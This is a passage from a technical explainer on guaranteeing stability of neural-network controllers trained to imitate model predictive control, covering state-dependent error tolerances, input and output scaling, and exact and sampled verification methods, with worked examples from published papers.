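This is the same choice as for the robot, where requiring faster progress reduced the allowed error from 0.4x to 0.1x, with x being the distance from the goal. A network whose error is close to the limit may still converge quickly, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

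The limit on c₈ also determines the size of the residual set under a uniform error bound. Dividing the equation for the residual set by the square of its radius gives the condition on c₈ with an equals sign. A uniform error δ therefore leaves a residual set of radius δ/0.00118, the distance at which the relative bound would allow an error of δ. The uniform bound is stricter than necessary beyond this distance and too loose to guarantee further progress within it.

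### A floor near the target and a ceiling far away

At the target, the relative bound allows no error at all, and a trained network normally has some, so Li and You stop tightening the bound at a floor. They also stop loosening it at a ceiling, because a large error far from the target could violate the limits on the action. The resulting tolerance is

δ(x) = min(ceiling, max(floor, c₈‖x‖)).

The floor depends on how close to the target the designer wants the system to get. If the system has to end up within a distance r, the floor is √(c₁/c₆)·r, which is 0.00118r for the double integrator. For r = 0.1, the tolerance is about 0.00012 near the target and rises in proportion to the distance. With c₈ close to its limit, the tolerance reaches its ceiling of 0.00779 at a distance of about 6.6, a figure again calculated from the published constants, not given by Li and You. The error allowed there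 is 66 times as large as near the target. A uniform bound that guaranteed the same final distance would be 0.00012 in every state.

The ceiling in this example is half of the largest uniform error for which the residual set still fits inside S. The limit on the action is 1, which is far larger, so it does not determine the ceiling. Li and You include the factor of one half as a safety margin and call the choice conservative. The set S extends between 3.4 and 10.95 from the target, depending on the direction, so in some directions it ends before the tolerance reaches the ceiling. At the farthest state, the relative bound alone would allow an error of 0.0129, and the ceiling reduces this by about 40%.

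With a floor, the system no longer converges to the target itself, and the proof has to combine two arguments. At distances of more than floor/c₈, where the relative bound applies, the cost shrinks by a fixed percentage per step. Closer in, the analysis for a uniform error applies, with the floor as the error. The system may cross back and forth between the two areas, because a step that lowers the cost can still increase the distance, for example when the cart picks up speed as it approaches the target. The proof still holds because in both areas the cost falls as long as it is above c₆ times the square of the floor, and once it is below that level it stays there. Li and You choose the floor so that all states below this level lie within the target set.

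There are two ways to do without a floor. The first, from Fabiani and Goulart, limits how fast the error may change near the target by bounding the error's Lipschitz constant. If the error is exactly zero at the target, this amounts to a relative bound, and the system converges to the target. If the error is not zero there, the network pushes the system off the target. They tested six networks on systems of up to four masses connected by springs and dampers. All six met the condition on the largest error, but only four met the condition on how fast it changes. The other two exceeded that limit by factors of about 8 and 11, yet their average control cost was nearly the same as the MPC's.

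Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use the same remedy as Yu and colleagues, letting a linear controller take over inside a small set around the target. The system must then check at every step whether the state is inside this set, and the network must still meet a uniform bound outside it.

### Loose tolerances close to the constraints

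A cart near the end of its track is far from the target, so it gets the loosest tolerance, although it has little room for error. For the robot beside the wall, we took the smaller of two limits. Li and You handle constraints on the action by changing what the network learns, and constraints on the state by choosing S, rather than by calculating a second limit.

The MPC accelerates or brakes the cart as hard as it can in 72% of S, so the limits on the action matter in most states. Before training, Li and You therefore define a tightened set of the actions that remain permitted after any error of size up to ε. If the MPC's action lies outside this set, the network learns the closest action inside it.

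Suppose the network's output may differ from the MPC's action by at most 0.0078. For the cart, half of this goes into tightening the limits, so ε = 0.0039. Where the MPC commands an acceleration of 1, the network is trained to output 0.9961. If it stays within 0.0039 of that, its output lies between 0.9922 and 1, which is within both the limit and the allowed error. The method changes only the training data, so it adds no computing time while the system runs.

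The network's share of δ can be much smaller than half if a system has several actuators of unequal strength. In general, ε is δ·d/(2D), where d is the radius of the largest ball of permitted actions centered at zero, and D is the size of the largest permitted action. If one actuator ranges from −1 to 1 and another from −0.1 to 0.1, the network's error can be at most about 5% of δ.

To keep the state within its limits, Li and You define S as the set of states with a cost of at most γ, and choose γ so that S lies strictly inside the region where the MPC's optimization problem has a solution. Every state in S respects the limits on position and velocity, so the system stays within them as long as no error pushes it out of S. For the cart, γ is 185.9, and at the edge of S the MPC removes at least 11.7 from the cost in one step. The farthest state is 10.95 from the target, where an error at the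 ceiling adds at most 56.84 × 10.95 × 0.00779 + 246.9 × 0.00779², or about 4.9. The next state therefore has a cost of at most about 179, which keeps it inside S. The same calculation guarantees that the cart stays in S for errors up to about 0.0187. On this system, staying within the limits is therefore the less demanding requirement, even at the edge.

This calculation has a gap, because v(x) exists only where the MPC's problem has a solution. If an error pushed the system to a state where the problem has no solution, there would be no cost to compare with γ. Li and You close the gap by increasing the error gradually from zero to its full size, which moves the next state along a straight line that starts inside S. Wherever the cost exists on this line, it is below γ by the calculation above. A point with cost below γ lies strictly inside the region with solutions, so the line cannot cross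 the edge of that region.

This protection reduces the operating range. For the cart, S covers 74% of the area in which the MPC has a solution. In the other 26%, the MPC can still plan a safe path, but the network has no guarantee.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof applies to linear systems with exactly known matrices A and B and no external disturbances. Li and You leave nonlinear systems, moving targets and systems that change over time to future work. The step that derives the state-dependent slope from the MPC's cost does not carry over directly to nonlinear systems, because their planned states and actions may not be piecewise linear functions of the current state.

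A slight error in the model acts as an additional error, and near the target it can easily exceed the floor. Suppose uneven track or wind changes the cart's acceleration by about 0.0009. Even with a perfect network, the proof then guarantees only that the cart gets within about 0.77 of the target. Reducing the network's error there to a hundredth of 0.0009 would require much more training and barely change this guarantee, so it makes sense to account for known disturbances when setting the floor.

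The constants also become less reliable for larger systems. Li and You's second example is a chain of masses and springs with twelve state variables. Calculating the MPC's formula in every region is impractical for this system, so they estimate several constants from sampled states instead. They set c₈ to 90% of its limit and obtain c₈ = 0.038 and a ceiling of 0.051, so the tolerance reaches the ceiling at a distance of about 1.3. As with the simulated reactor, the guarantee may not hold between the samples.

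On the double integrator, where the constants come from the exact formula, the guarantee is very conservative. Each constant describes the worst state for one quantity, and the proof combines them as if all the worst cases occurred together. For instance, c₂ comes from a state whose cost is 15.83 times the squared distance, and c₁ comes from a different state, whose cost is only 1.069 times the squared distance. In 60 simulated runs from close to the edge of S, the certified network brought the cart into the guaranteed set within 9 steps, and the cart then continued to the target. The proof guarantees only that the cost above the final level shrinks by about 3% per step. At that rate, the cost would take about 175 steps to fall below twice the final level.

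A designer can avoid some of this caution by checking directly that the cost falls, without first converting the requirement into a bound on the error. The check then does not penalize errors that push the system towards the target. Li and You suggest training networks on this condition, because their convergence proof for a uniform error uses only this condition. Schwan and colleagues check a condition of this type on trained networks. In their experiments, this check confirmed stability for more networks than Fabiani and Goulart's error limits did, but its optimization problems took more computation to solve.

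## Building a network that is most accurate where the tolerance is tight

For the cart on its track, the tolerance can be 66 times tighter near the target than far away. The usual way of training a network does not account for this difference. Training adjusts the network to minimize a loss, typically the average squared difference between its actions and the MPC's over a large set of example states, and this average gives errors of the same size equal weight wherever they occur.

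### Why ordinary training gives a nearly flat error

The robot's tolerance was 0.4 times its distance to the goal. An error of 4 metres at a distance of 10 metres uses up the whole tolerance, as does an error of 4 centimetres at 10 centimetres. But the 4-metre error counts 10,000 times as much in the squared loss, so reducing the 4-centimetre error barely lowers the loss. When Li and You trained a network for a uniform error bound, its error was almost the same at every distance, about 0.001 near the target.

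Examples near the target are also scarce. With n state variables, the share of a region's volume within a small distance of the target is proportional to the nth power of that distance. In the chain of masses with twelve state variables, the certified region extends at least 1.9 from the target in every direction. If a designer samples it uniformly, fewer than one example in 10¹⁵ lies within 0.1 of the target, so even millions of examples would almost certainly include none that close.

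A network can therefore have good average accuracy and still fail as a controller. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, trained networks to fly a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. Many of them failed to stabilize it despite good accuracy on test data. In one simulation, the aircraft followed the optimal path closely, then suddenly became unstable and settled in the wrong steady state.

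### Weighting the loss and placing the examples

The simplest remedy is to divide each error by δ(x) before squaring it. The robot's two errors then count equally, and the network meets its tolerance wherever the ratio ‖error‖/δ(x) is at most 1. A low average ratio is not enough, because the ratio could be 0.5 in most states and 3 in a few. Li and You therefore suggest, as future work, minimizing a smooth approximation of the largest ratio and adding new examples in the states where the ratio is largest.

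Yu and colleagues chose a loss that has the opposite effect. For an error of size e, it grows like log(1 + e²/ω²), with ω set to 0.00026, the same as their error bound. An error of ten times the bound then adds about 7 times as much to the loss as an error at the bound, whereas with a squared loss it would add 100 times as much. This limits the influence of a few badly fitted examples, but those are the examples that break a bound meant to hold in every state. Limiting their influence may be one reason why 9% of the sampled runs exceeded the bound.

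The 2022 paper *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* weights the error in a related way, but adjusts an MPC to match a given kind of network. It bounds the squared error by the sum of a constant and a term that grows with the squared distance from the target, and lets the designer choose how much each counts.

The designer can also place more examples where the tolerance is tight. The proof by Alsmeier and colleagues requires a training example close to every state, and *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) derives a similar error bound. Both use one error bound ε for the whole region, but the argument only compares a state with its nearest example, so it still works if δ(x) replaces ε. The error permitted on the examples must then shrink with δ(x).

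Spacing the training examples in proportion to the tolerance would greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the tolerance is proportional to the distance from the target, and compare the states between 0.1 and 1 metre away with those between 1 and 10 metres away. In n dimensions, the outer shell has 10ⁿ times the volume, but its examples can be ten times as far apart in each direction, so both shells need the same number. Getting ten times closer to the target therefore adds one more shell of examples, whereas under a uniform tolerance it would multiply the total number by 10ⁿ.

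### Building in the linear law near the target

Close to the target, engineers usually know a good controller already. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal linear controller for the system as it behaves near the target, and its action is u = Kx. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues build this law into the network. Leaving out the limits on the action, one of their designs is

u(x) = Kx + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x,

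where N is an ordinary network, the target is at x = 0, and N′(0) is the slope of N there.

Subtracting N(0) makes the action at the target exactly right, but the error must also grow slowly enough with distance from the target, as in Fabiani and Goulart's condition. For the cart, the error's slope would have to stay below about 0.0012, while the MPC's own action has a slope of up to 1.4. Subtracting N′(0)x as well removes this difficulty near the target. The whole controller then has slope K at the target, whatever N has learned. For smooth functions, the remaining error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so close enough to the target it is smaller than any given relative bound.

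The system is therefore stable near the target even if the network is poorly trained. In simulations of the aircraft and of an unstable fluid-like system, these designs always stabilized the system at least locally, while standard networks sometimes failed. Computing N′(0) slows training, but the designer can store it afterwards, so the controller runs just as fast. The guarantee does not set a minimum size for the stable neighbourhood, and further out the network is as unreliable as any other.

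Near the target, an MPC of a linear system applies exactly Kx. If this linear term were built into the learned controller, the network would only have to learn the remainder, which is zero near the target. Li and You suggest this for future work. Yu and colleagues instead switch to the linear controller inside a small set. They point out that the switch may jolt the system, which a built-in term would avoid.

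### Scaling the output and the input

Li and You's own method changes what the network has to learn. Let δ̄ be the ceiling, the largest tolerance anywhere, and define

β(x) = δ(x)/δ̄.

This factor is 1 far from the target and small close to it. An ordinary network N, the inner network, computes a value, and the controller multiplies it by β(x):

u_nn(x) = β(x)·N(T(x)).

T is a function that stretches the input, explained below. If u(x) is the MPC's action, the inner network has to learn u(x)/β(x), and

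‖u_nn(x) − u(x)‖ = β(x)·‖N(T(x)) − u(x)/β(x)‖.

If the inner network's error is at most δ̄ in every state, the controller's error is at most β(x)·δ̄, which equals δ(x). Ordinary training, which gives a uniform error, therefore produces a controller whose error varies with the state as the designer wants. Li and You compare this to some digital converters, which round a signal in fine steps for small values and coarse steps for large ones.

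Dividing by a small β has the drawback of making the function steeper. Suppose the robot's tolerance has a floor of 4 centimetres, reached 10 centimetres from the goal, and a ceiling of 4 metres, reached 10 metres from the goal. The reference controller moves the robot by half the remaining distance.

| Distance to goal | Tolerance δ | β | Reference move | Value the inner network learns | Stretched distance |
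|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 4 cm | 0.01 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| 10 cm | 4 cm | 0.01 | 5 cm | 5 m | 20 m |
| 1 m | 40 cm | 0.1 | 50 cm | 5 m | 66 m |
| 10 m | 4 m | 1 | 5 m | 5 m | 112 m |

Without stretching, the inner network would have to learn a value that rises to 5 metres within the first 10 centimetres. That is a slope of 50, compared with 0.5 for the original controller, and steep functions are hard to learn accurately. The function T spreads these 10 centimetres over 20 metres, which reduces the slope to 0.25.

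T keeps the direction from the target and changes only the distance. At each point, it stretches the distance by a factor of 2/β until the tolerance reaches its ceiling, and by a factor of 1 beyond that. Dividing by β multiplies the slope by 1/β, and the change in β with distance can add as much slope again, so Li and You use 2/β. They prove that the function the inner network learns is then never steeper than the MPC's action.

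The drawback is a larger range of inputs, which for the robot grows from 10 metres to 112. Stretching everything by a factor of 100 would have increased it to 1,000 metres. The increase is moderate because the stretching weakens as β rises. Between the floor and the ceiling, the stretched distance grows with the logarithm of the true distance, so each tenfold increase in true distance adds 46 metres to the stretched distance.

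Li and You again leave room for the network's error so that the action stays within its limits. Here they shrink the MPC's action towards zero by a fraction proportional to β. For the cart, the inner network's error must stay below 0.0039, as before, no matter how close to the target the cart has to get.

### How large a network the theory asks for

The network size needed depends on how many states the network must distinguish. If a function has slope L and the permitted error is δ, its value can change by δ over a distance of δ/L. A region of radius D in n dimensions contains roughly (L·D/δ)ⁿ cells of that width. Li and You's theorem requires the network's squared width times its squared depth to be at least proportional to this number, up to a logarithmic factor.

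Under a uniform tolerance, δ must equal the floor everywhere, so D/δ is D/floor. Under the graded tolerance, the inner network only has to meet the ceiling, on a somewhat larger region, and the term becomes

D/δ̄ + (1 + 2·ln(δ̄/floor))/c₈.

The floor is proportional to the radius r of the target set. As r shrinks, the size bound grows as a power of 1/r for a uniform tolerance, but only as a power of log(1/r) for the graded tolerance.

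The constants for the cart give an idea of the difference. With the width fixed at about 666,000 and c₈ at 90% of its limit, these numbers of layers are sufficient:

| Target radius | Layers, uniform tolerance | Layers, graded tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,500 | 9,300 |
| 0.1 | 145,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,450,000 | 22,800 |

Each tenfold reduction in the radius multiplies the depth by ten under the uniform tolerance and adds about 6,800 layers under the graded one. For a radius above about 2, the graded tolerance needs the larger network, because the stretched region increases the network's size more than the looser tolerance reduces it. The difference in network size between the two tolerances grows quickly with the number of state variables. For the twelve-state masses, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the required product of squared width and depth by 10²⁴ under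 the uniform tolerance and by about 10⁴ under the graded one.

None of these networks is practical. Even for the largest uniform error it allows on the cart, the theorem prescribes about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters, although Li and You certified a trained network with 177. The theorem has to cover every function with the same maximum slope, however jagged, while the MPC's action for the cart consists of 115 linear pieces. Li and You hope to use this structure to improve the bounds. Until then, the bounds don't help in choosing a network size. They also don't prove that a uniform tolerance requires a larger network.

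### Two networks for the oscillating masses

Li and You tested the scaling on the chain of six masses, whose twelve state variables are the positions and velocities. Three actuators push on the masses, each with an action between −0.5 and 0.5. For target radii of 0.1 and 0.001, they trained one network for the uniform tolerance and one with scaling, each with 77,187 parameters in three hidden layers. Each network had two million training examples. For the scaled networks, 400,000 of these came from uniform sampling in the stretched coordinates, which places far more examples close to the target. They measured the errors on 300,000 new states and simulated 40 runs starting near the edge of the certified region.

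| Target radius | Network | Test states within its tolerance | Final distance from target | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Uniform | 99.9% | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | Scaled | 99.9% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | Uniform | 0.02% | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | Scaled | 99.4% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18 |

At a radius of 0.1, the floor is about 0.0043. The uniform network's error of about 0.001 is already below that, so scaling is not needed to reach the target set. At a radius of 0.001, the floor drops to about 0.000043, and the uniform network's error exceeds it almost everywhere.

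The 0.02% figure makes the uniform network look worse than it is, because each network is measured against its own tolerance. The uniform network's error has to stay below 0.000043 even at the edge of the region, where the graded tolerance is 0.051. Its largest error was 0.008, which the graded tolerance allows at distances of about 0.21 or more from the target, so under that tolerance the network could fail only at test states closer to the target. A designer can gain a lot just by checking an ordinary network against δ(x) before changing how it is trained.

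In the simulated runs, the uniform network brought the masses to rest about 0.0009 from the target, just inside the radius of 0.001 but outside the smaller set that the proof uses. The scaled network entered that set within 44 steps and ended up more than 2,000 times closer to the target. Most of this improvement comes from multiplying by β. At the target, the scaled network's action was off by 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, but its inner network was off by about 0.0004, not much better than the uniform network's 0.0011.

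Whether the extra precision is worthwhile depends on where the system spends its time. In runs of 1,000 steps that started 0.001 from the target, the uniform networks accumulated about 340 and 560 times the MPC's cost, because they settled slightly off the target and kept incurring cost there. The scaled networks stayed within 4% of the MPC's cost. These ratios are large partly because the MPC's cost from such a close start is tiny. In runs from near the edge, the scaled networks cost 0.05 to 0.06% more than the MPC, and the uniform ones only about 0.009% more. Scaling therefore suits a system that has to hold a position very precisely for a long time, while the uniform network is better for one that mostly moves between distant positions or can stop anywhere within 0.1 of its target.

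The scaled networks' largest errors, 0.09 and 0.18, also exceed the theory's ceiling of 0.051, and 0.18 is more than a third of the largest permitted action. The networks exceeded the tolerance at roughly 300 of the 300,000 test states for the larger target and 1,800 for the smaller one. The masses never left the certified region in the 40 runs for each network, but the convergence proof does not apply to these networks because it requires the tolerance to hold at every state in that region. Meeting the tolerance at every test state would not have proved that it holds throughout the region.

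## Checking that a trained network stays within its tolerance

A designer can also cover the states between the test samples by searching for the worst state exactly, bounding the error with one inequality for the whole region, or using slopes to bound the error between training examples. Random sampling gives a weaker result that covers only a share of the states. A fifth method checks directly that the value of the cost function falls, without bounding the error.

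### Searching for the worst state exactly

Most of the networks described so far consist of neurons that compute z = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. Such a neuron is either on (z = a) or off (z = 0), and for a fixed pattern of on and off neurons the network is a linear function. In principle, one could find the largest error for every pattern, but a network of only 24 neurons has up to 17 million patterns.

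Mixed-integer programming organizes this search. Each neuron gets a variable β, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If a lies between −2 and 3, four linear inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a + 2(1 − β), z ≤ 3β

The constraints force z = a when β = 1 and z = 0 when β = 0. The solver first lets every β take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the error. It then fixes each neuron's β at 0 or 1, one neuron at a time, and drops every branch whose upper limit is below the largest error found so far. When it finishes, it returns the largest error in the region and the state where that error occurs.

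The problem must also include the reference controller. Schwan and colleagues describe an MPC by the conditions that make a plan optimal, with one on/off variable for each inequality in the plan. They tested this on a power converter whose state is a current and a voltage. Their MPC tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its action, and a network with two layers of 50 neurons passed with a worst-case error of 0.073.

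For the cart on its track, Li and You already had the MPC's formula in each of its 115 regions. Their certified network has three hidden layers of eight neurons, with 177 parameters in all, and they trained it to minimize a smooth approximation of the largest error instead of the average error. It imitates the MPC's action cut off at ±0.99911, so that its output stays within the limits of ±1. Using the search, they proved that the network is never more than 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ away from this modified action. The cut-off changes the MPC's action by up to 8.91 × 10⁻⁴, so the certified error against the MPC itself is the sum of the two, 9.05 × 10⁻⁴.

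Nearly all of the certified error therefore comes from the cut-off, which matters only where the MPC accelerates or brakes almost as hard as it can. According to the published constants, no such states lie within 0.7 of the target, so the error there is at most 1.43 × 10⁻⁵. If we apply the convergence proof to this inner area alone, a cart that starts with a cost below 0.52 is guaranteed to end up within 0.012 of the target, compared with 0.77 when one error bound is used for the whole region. Li and You do not make this calculation, but it may help explain why the cart continued to the target in their 60 simulated runs.

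To check a tolerance that varies, the solver can maximize the error minus δ(x) instead of the error alone. If the largest value is negative, the network meets its tolerance everywhere. The solver requires δ(x) to be piecewise linear, but the distance ‖x‖ is not. A designer can replace ‖x‖ with the largest absolute value among the state variables, which never exceeds it. This makes the tolerance stricter than necessary, by a factor of up to 1.4 for two state variables and 3.5 for twelve. The designer can also divide the region into rings and search each ring with its own fixed limit.

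### One inequality for the whole region

*Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* avoids the search through on/off patterns. The method starts from quadratic facts about the neurons and the MPC. Every neuron of the kind above satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0, for example. A solver then looks for weights with which these facts add up to

‖error‖² ≤ γₓ‖x‖² + γ

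for every state in a box. It chooses the weights, γₓ and γ together so that the bound is as small as possible. This is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that solvers can handle without branching. The method also works for smooth neurons, which the inequalities with β cannot describe exactly. It covers MPCs with a linear model and limits on the action, but not limits on the state.

The bound has almost the same shape as the tolerance for convergence. If γ is zero, the error is at most √γₓ times the distance from the target, which is Li and You's relative bound. To guarantee convergence for the cart with c₈ at 90% of its limit, γₓ would have to be at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If γ is not zero, suppose the tolerance is max(f, c‖x‖), with a floor f and a slope c. The tightest point is then the distance f/c, where the floor ends, and the network meets the tolerance everywhere if

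γₓ/c² + γ/f² ≤ 1.

A ceiling adds one more condition, at the edge of the region.

The researchers tried the method on a system with two state variables and an action between −0.1 and 0.1. They trained ten networks of each of five sizes, with 3 to 100 neurons in a single hidden layer. γ was zero in every case, so the certified error was zero at the target. For the small networks, the bound was close to the largest error found by sampling. The gap was wider for the larger networks because the quadratic facts describe each neuron only approximately, and the inaccuracies add up. A large network may therefore fail this check even if its actual error is small.

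### Covering the gaps between examples

The proof by Alsmeier and colleagues requires a training example close to every state x. If the network matches the MPC exactly at the examples, one must lie within δ(x)/L of x, where L = L_MPC + L_net is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the MPC and the network.

Take a system with one state variable between −10 and 10, and let L be 2.4. With a uniform tolerance of 0.01, each example covers 0.01/2.4 on either side, for a total width of about 0.0083. Covering the whole range takes 20/0.0083, or about 2,400 examples.

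Suppose the tolerance is instead max(0.01, 0.05|x|). The floor of 0.01 applies between −0.2 and 0.2, where 48 examples are enough. Further out, an example at 0.5 covers the states from 0.490 to 0.511, and one at 5 covers 4.90 to 5.11. Each interval ends 4.3% further out than it begins, so covering the states from 0.2 to 10 takes ln(50)/ln(1.043), or about 94 examples on each side. The total is about 240, a tenth of what the uniform tolerance requires. With a floor of 0.001, the uniform tolerance would require 24,000 examples and the graded one about 350.

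Alsmeier and colleagues bound the error at each state separately, using the slope of the MPC near that state. The spacing between examples can therefore depend on the local slope as well as the tolerance. Where the MPC brakes as hard as it can, its action is constant, so only the network's slope affects the bound. Their experiments used one slope for the whole region, which is simpler but requires more examples.

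An upper limit on the network's slope is easy to calculate by multiplying the limits for its layers. For the reactor, the researchers set a limit of 3.5 and adjusted the weights during training to enforce it. The final value was 3.4999. The trained network was off by at most 0.0014 at the examples, although the design allowed 0.01. Substituting 0.0014 for 0.01 in the formula lowers the certified error from 0.05 to about 0.041. This is still 48 times the largest error they observed in simulation. Almost all of the certified error comes from multiplying slope by distance.

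Dense examples are not always enough. The MPC of a nonlinear system may switch abruptly between two plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Two states a millimetre apart can then have very different actions, so an example on one side of the switch can't be used to predict the action on the other. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore also require a state and its nearest example to lie in the same region where the MPC's action varies smoothly, and point out that close spacing alone does not ensure this.

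The method places no limit on the number of neurons, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and steep slopes increase it further. The drone has only two state variables but needed 1.2 million examples because the slopes of its MPC and network were about 20 and 25.

### Sampling with a stated confidence

Hertneck and colleagues check their network with random trials. According to Alsmeier and colleagues, the method uses a statistical test based on Hoeffding's inequality to determine whether the network passes. If the network fails, the designer generates more examples and trains it again.

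Suppose a network passes in a share p̂ of N independent trials, and let p be the true probability that it passes. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the two differ by no more than

√(ln(2/α) / (2N)).

For 10,000 trials and 99% confidence (α = 0.01), the margin is 0.0163, or about 1.6 percentage points. If the network passes in 99.5% of the trials, its true pass rate is at least 97.9%. Halving the margin requires four times as many trials.

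The formula does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, so the method works for systems far too large for an exact search. For the twelve-state chain of masses, Li and You's scaled network met the tolerance for the smaller target at 99.4% of 300,000 test states. The margin is 0.3 percentage points, so with 99% confidence the network meets its tolerance in at least 99.1% of states drawn in the same way. To use a state-dependent tolerance, the designer counts a trial as passed if the error at the sampled state x is at most δ(x).

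If no trial fails, a tighter bound is possible. A network that fails with probability p passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For 10,000 trials, this is below 1% when p exceeds 0.046%. Passing all 10,000 trials therefore limits the failure rate to 0.046%, with 99% confidence, instead of 1.6%.

The trials must be independent, so successive states in the same run don't count as separate trials. The 16,000 error measurements on the reactor came from 100 runs of 160 steps each. Even if all 100 starting states had been random, 100 runs without a failure would only show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 4.5% of runs fail. Perhaps for this reason, Yu and colleagues counted each of their 100,000 sampled runs as a single pass or fail.

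A network can also have a high pass rate and still fail in the states that matter most. Suppose a drone spends 0.1% of its time close to the ground. Among 10,000 random states, only about ten would be. The network could fail in all ten and still pass 99.9% of the trials. The designer therefore has to draw a separate sample of states close to the ground. With 10,000 trials in that sample, the margin is again about 1.6 percentage points, or 1.7 if both results have to hold together with 99% confidence.

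The size of each sample can depend on how harmful a failure would be. Showing with 99% confidence that a network fails less than once in a thousand visits takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, which may be enough where a failure causes a scrape. Where a failure could injure people and the limit is one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million trials.

### Checking directly that the cost falls

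A direct check can pass a controller whose error is large. Schwan and colleagues replaced a standard MPC on their power converter with a simplified learned controller whose action ranges from 0 to 1. Its worst error was 0.24, at zero current and 6.79 volts, which is close to the limit of 7 volts and far from the target of 5. A direct check still proved that the system is stable.

One of the two checks compares the optimal plan with the best plan that starts with the network's action. The latter may have a higher cost, but the difference must be less than the cost of the current step. Once the step is over, its cost drops out, so the rest of the plan has a lower cost than the optimal plan had before the step. The other check compares the optimal cost before and after the step. Both checks require the solver to handle two plans at once, and the difference between two quadratic costs makes the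 problem harder than finding the largest error.

On a double integrator similar to Li and You's cart, none of their networks met Fabiani and Goulart's limit of 0.0010 on the error near the target. The direct check still proved that most of them converge, but it failed for some networks with a single layer of 8 to 12 neurons.

The direct check still uses the MPC's cost as the Lyapunov function. If the designer has another Lyapunov function, such as the squared distance, the check does not need the MPC. The designer can divide the region into boxes and calculate the range of actions the network could output in each one. A box passes if the Lyapunov function falls for every combination of a state in the box and an action in this range. Otherwise, the designer splits the box and checks the smaller boxes.

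*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) compares ways to calculate these ranges. The simplest, interval bound propagation, calculates a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, layer by layer. It ignores how neurons depend on each other, so if two neurons both lie between 0 and 1, it gives their difference a range of −1 to 1, even if they are always equal. These inaccuracies grow exponentially with the depth of the network. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each neuron by one linear function of the input from below and another from above, which preserves some of the dependence and usually gives narrower ranges.

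The robot example shows how finely each part of the range must be split. The robot is x metres from the goal, an action u changes that distance to x + u, and the distance has to shrink by at least 10% per step. Suppose the network commands u = −0.5x, but the designer knows only the range of actions on each interval. For distances between a and b, the action lies between −0.5b and −0.5a, so the next distance is at most b − 0.5a. This has to be at most 0.9a, so an interval passes if b ≤ 1.4a.

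The interval from 5 to 10 metres fails the check, so it is split in half. The half from 7.5 to 10 metres passes. The half from 5 to 7.5 metres fails, but both of its halves pass, so three intervals cover the range from 5 to 10 metres. The same pattern repeats from 2.5 to 5 metres and each time the distance halves again, so 21 intervals cover everything from 10 metres down to 8 centimetres. An even grid with intervals as narrow as the smallest of these would need about 500.

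Intervals must be split more finely where the margin is small. If the network commands only −0.11x, the distance shrinks by 11% per step, just over the required 10%. An interval then passes only if b ≤ 1.01a, and covering 5 to 10 metres takes at least 70 intervals instead of three. With u = −0.1x, the network meets the requirement exactly, but no interval of nonzero width passes. The designer does not need to know in advance where the margins are small, because the intervals there keep failing.

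Linear bounds reduce the splitting. If the designer can show that the action lies within r of −0.5x, the next distance is at most 0.5x + r. The whole interval from 5 to 10 metres then passes in a single check if r is at most 2 metres. The margin is zero at the goal, so splitting would never end there. The designer has to stop splitting at some small distance from the goal and prove the remaining region separately, for instance by using a linear controller there.

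The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving a box once along each variable gives 4 boxes for the two-state cart and 4,096 for the twelve-state system of masses.

### How large a problem these methods can handle

The worst-case time for an exact search grows exponentially with the number of neurons and the number of MPC constraints. Sosnin and Tsay measured solve times for a system with four state variables and two actions. They trained 200 networks with 60 neurons each, 100 in each of two shapes, and gave the solver an hour per problem on a server, using up to 32 threads. For each network, they searched for the largest error relative to an MPC that plans nine steps ahead. In a separate problem, they calculated how far the system could move in a given direction within four steps under the network alone.

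| Problem | Solved, six layers of 10 neurons | Solved, one layer of 60 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error against the MPC | 63 to 73 of 100 | 19 to 25 of 100 |
| Farthest state after four steps | 73 to 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The ranges reflect different ways of calculating the limits on each neuron before the search. The second problem has no MPC, and it was easier even though it contains four copies of the network, one for each step. Sosnin and Tsay conclude that much of the first problem's difficulty comes from the MPC. This supports using checks that don't need a reference controller, although limiting the system's movement over four steps does not yet prove that it converges.

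Tighter limits on the neurons shorten the search but take time to calculate. For the six-layer networks in the second problem, exact limits took 19 minutes on average, after which the search took 6 seconds. Simple intervals took a fraction of a second, but the search then took about 17 minutes on the same problems, and it ran out of time for 24 of the 100 networks. Exact limits save time overall if the designer wants to check several directions, because they only have to be calculated once per network.

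A graded tolerance may also help. To prove that a network meets its tolerance, the solver can drop a branch as soon as the upper limit on the error is below δ(x) throughout that branch, without finding the largest error. This should happen much earlier for states far from the target, where the tolerance is 66 times looser, though neither Li and You nor Sosnin and Tsay tested it.

The exact searches described here involved two to four state variables and at most 100 neurons. Li and You's networks for the twelve-state masses have 576 neurons, and they tested these only at sampled states. Faster solvers and longer running times would make larger exact searches possible, but each additional neuron can double the number of on/off patterns. For systems as large as the twelve-state masses, engineers must often choose between sampling the whole region and proving a result for a small part of it.

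### When the check fails

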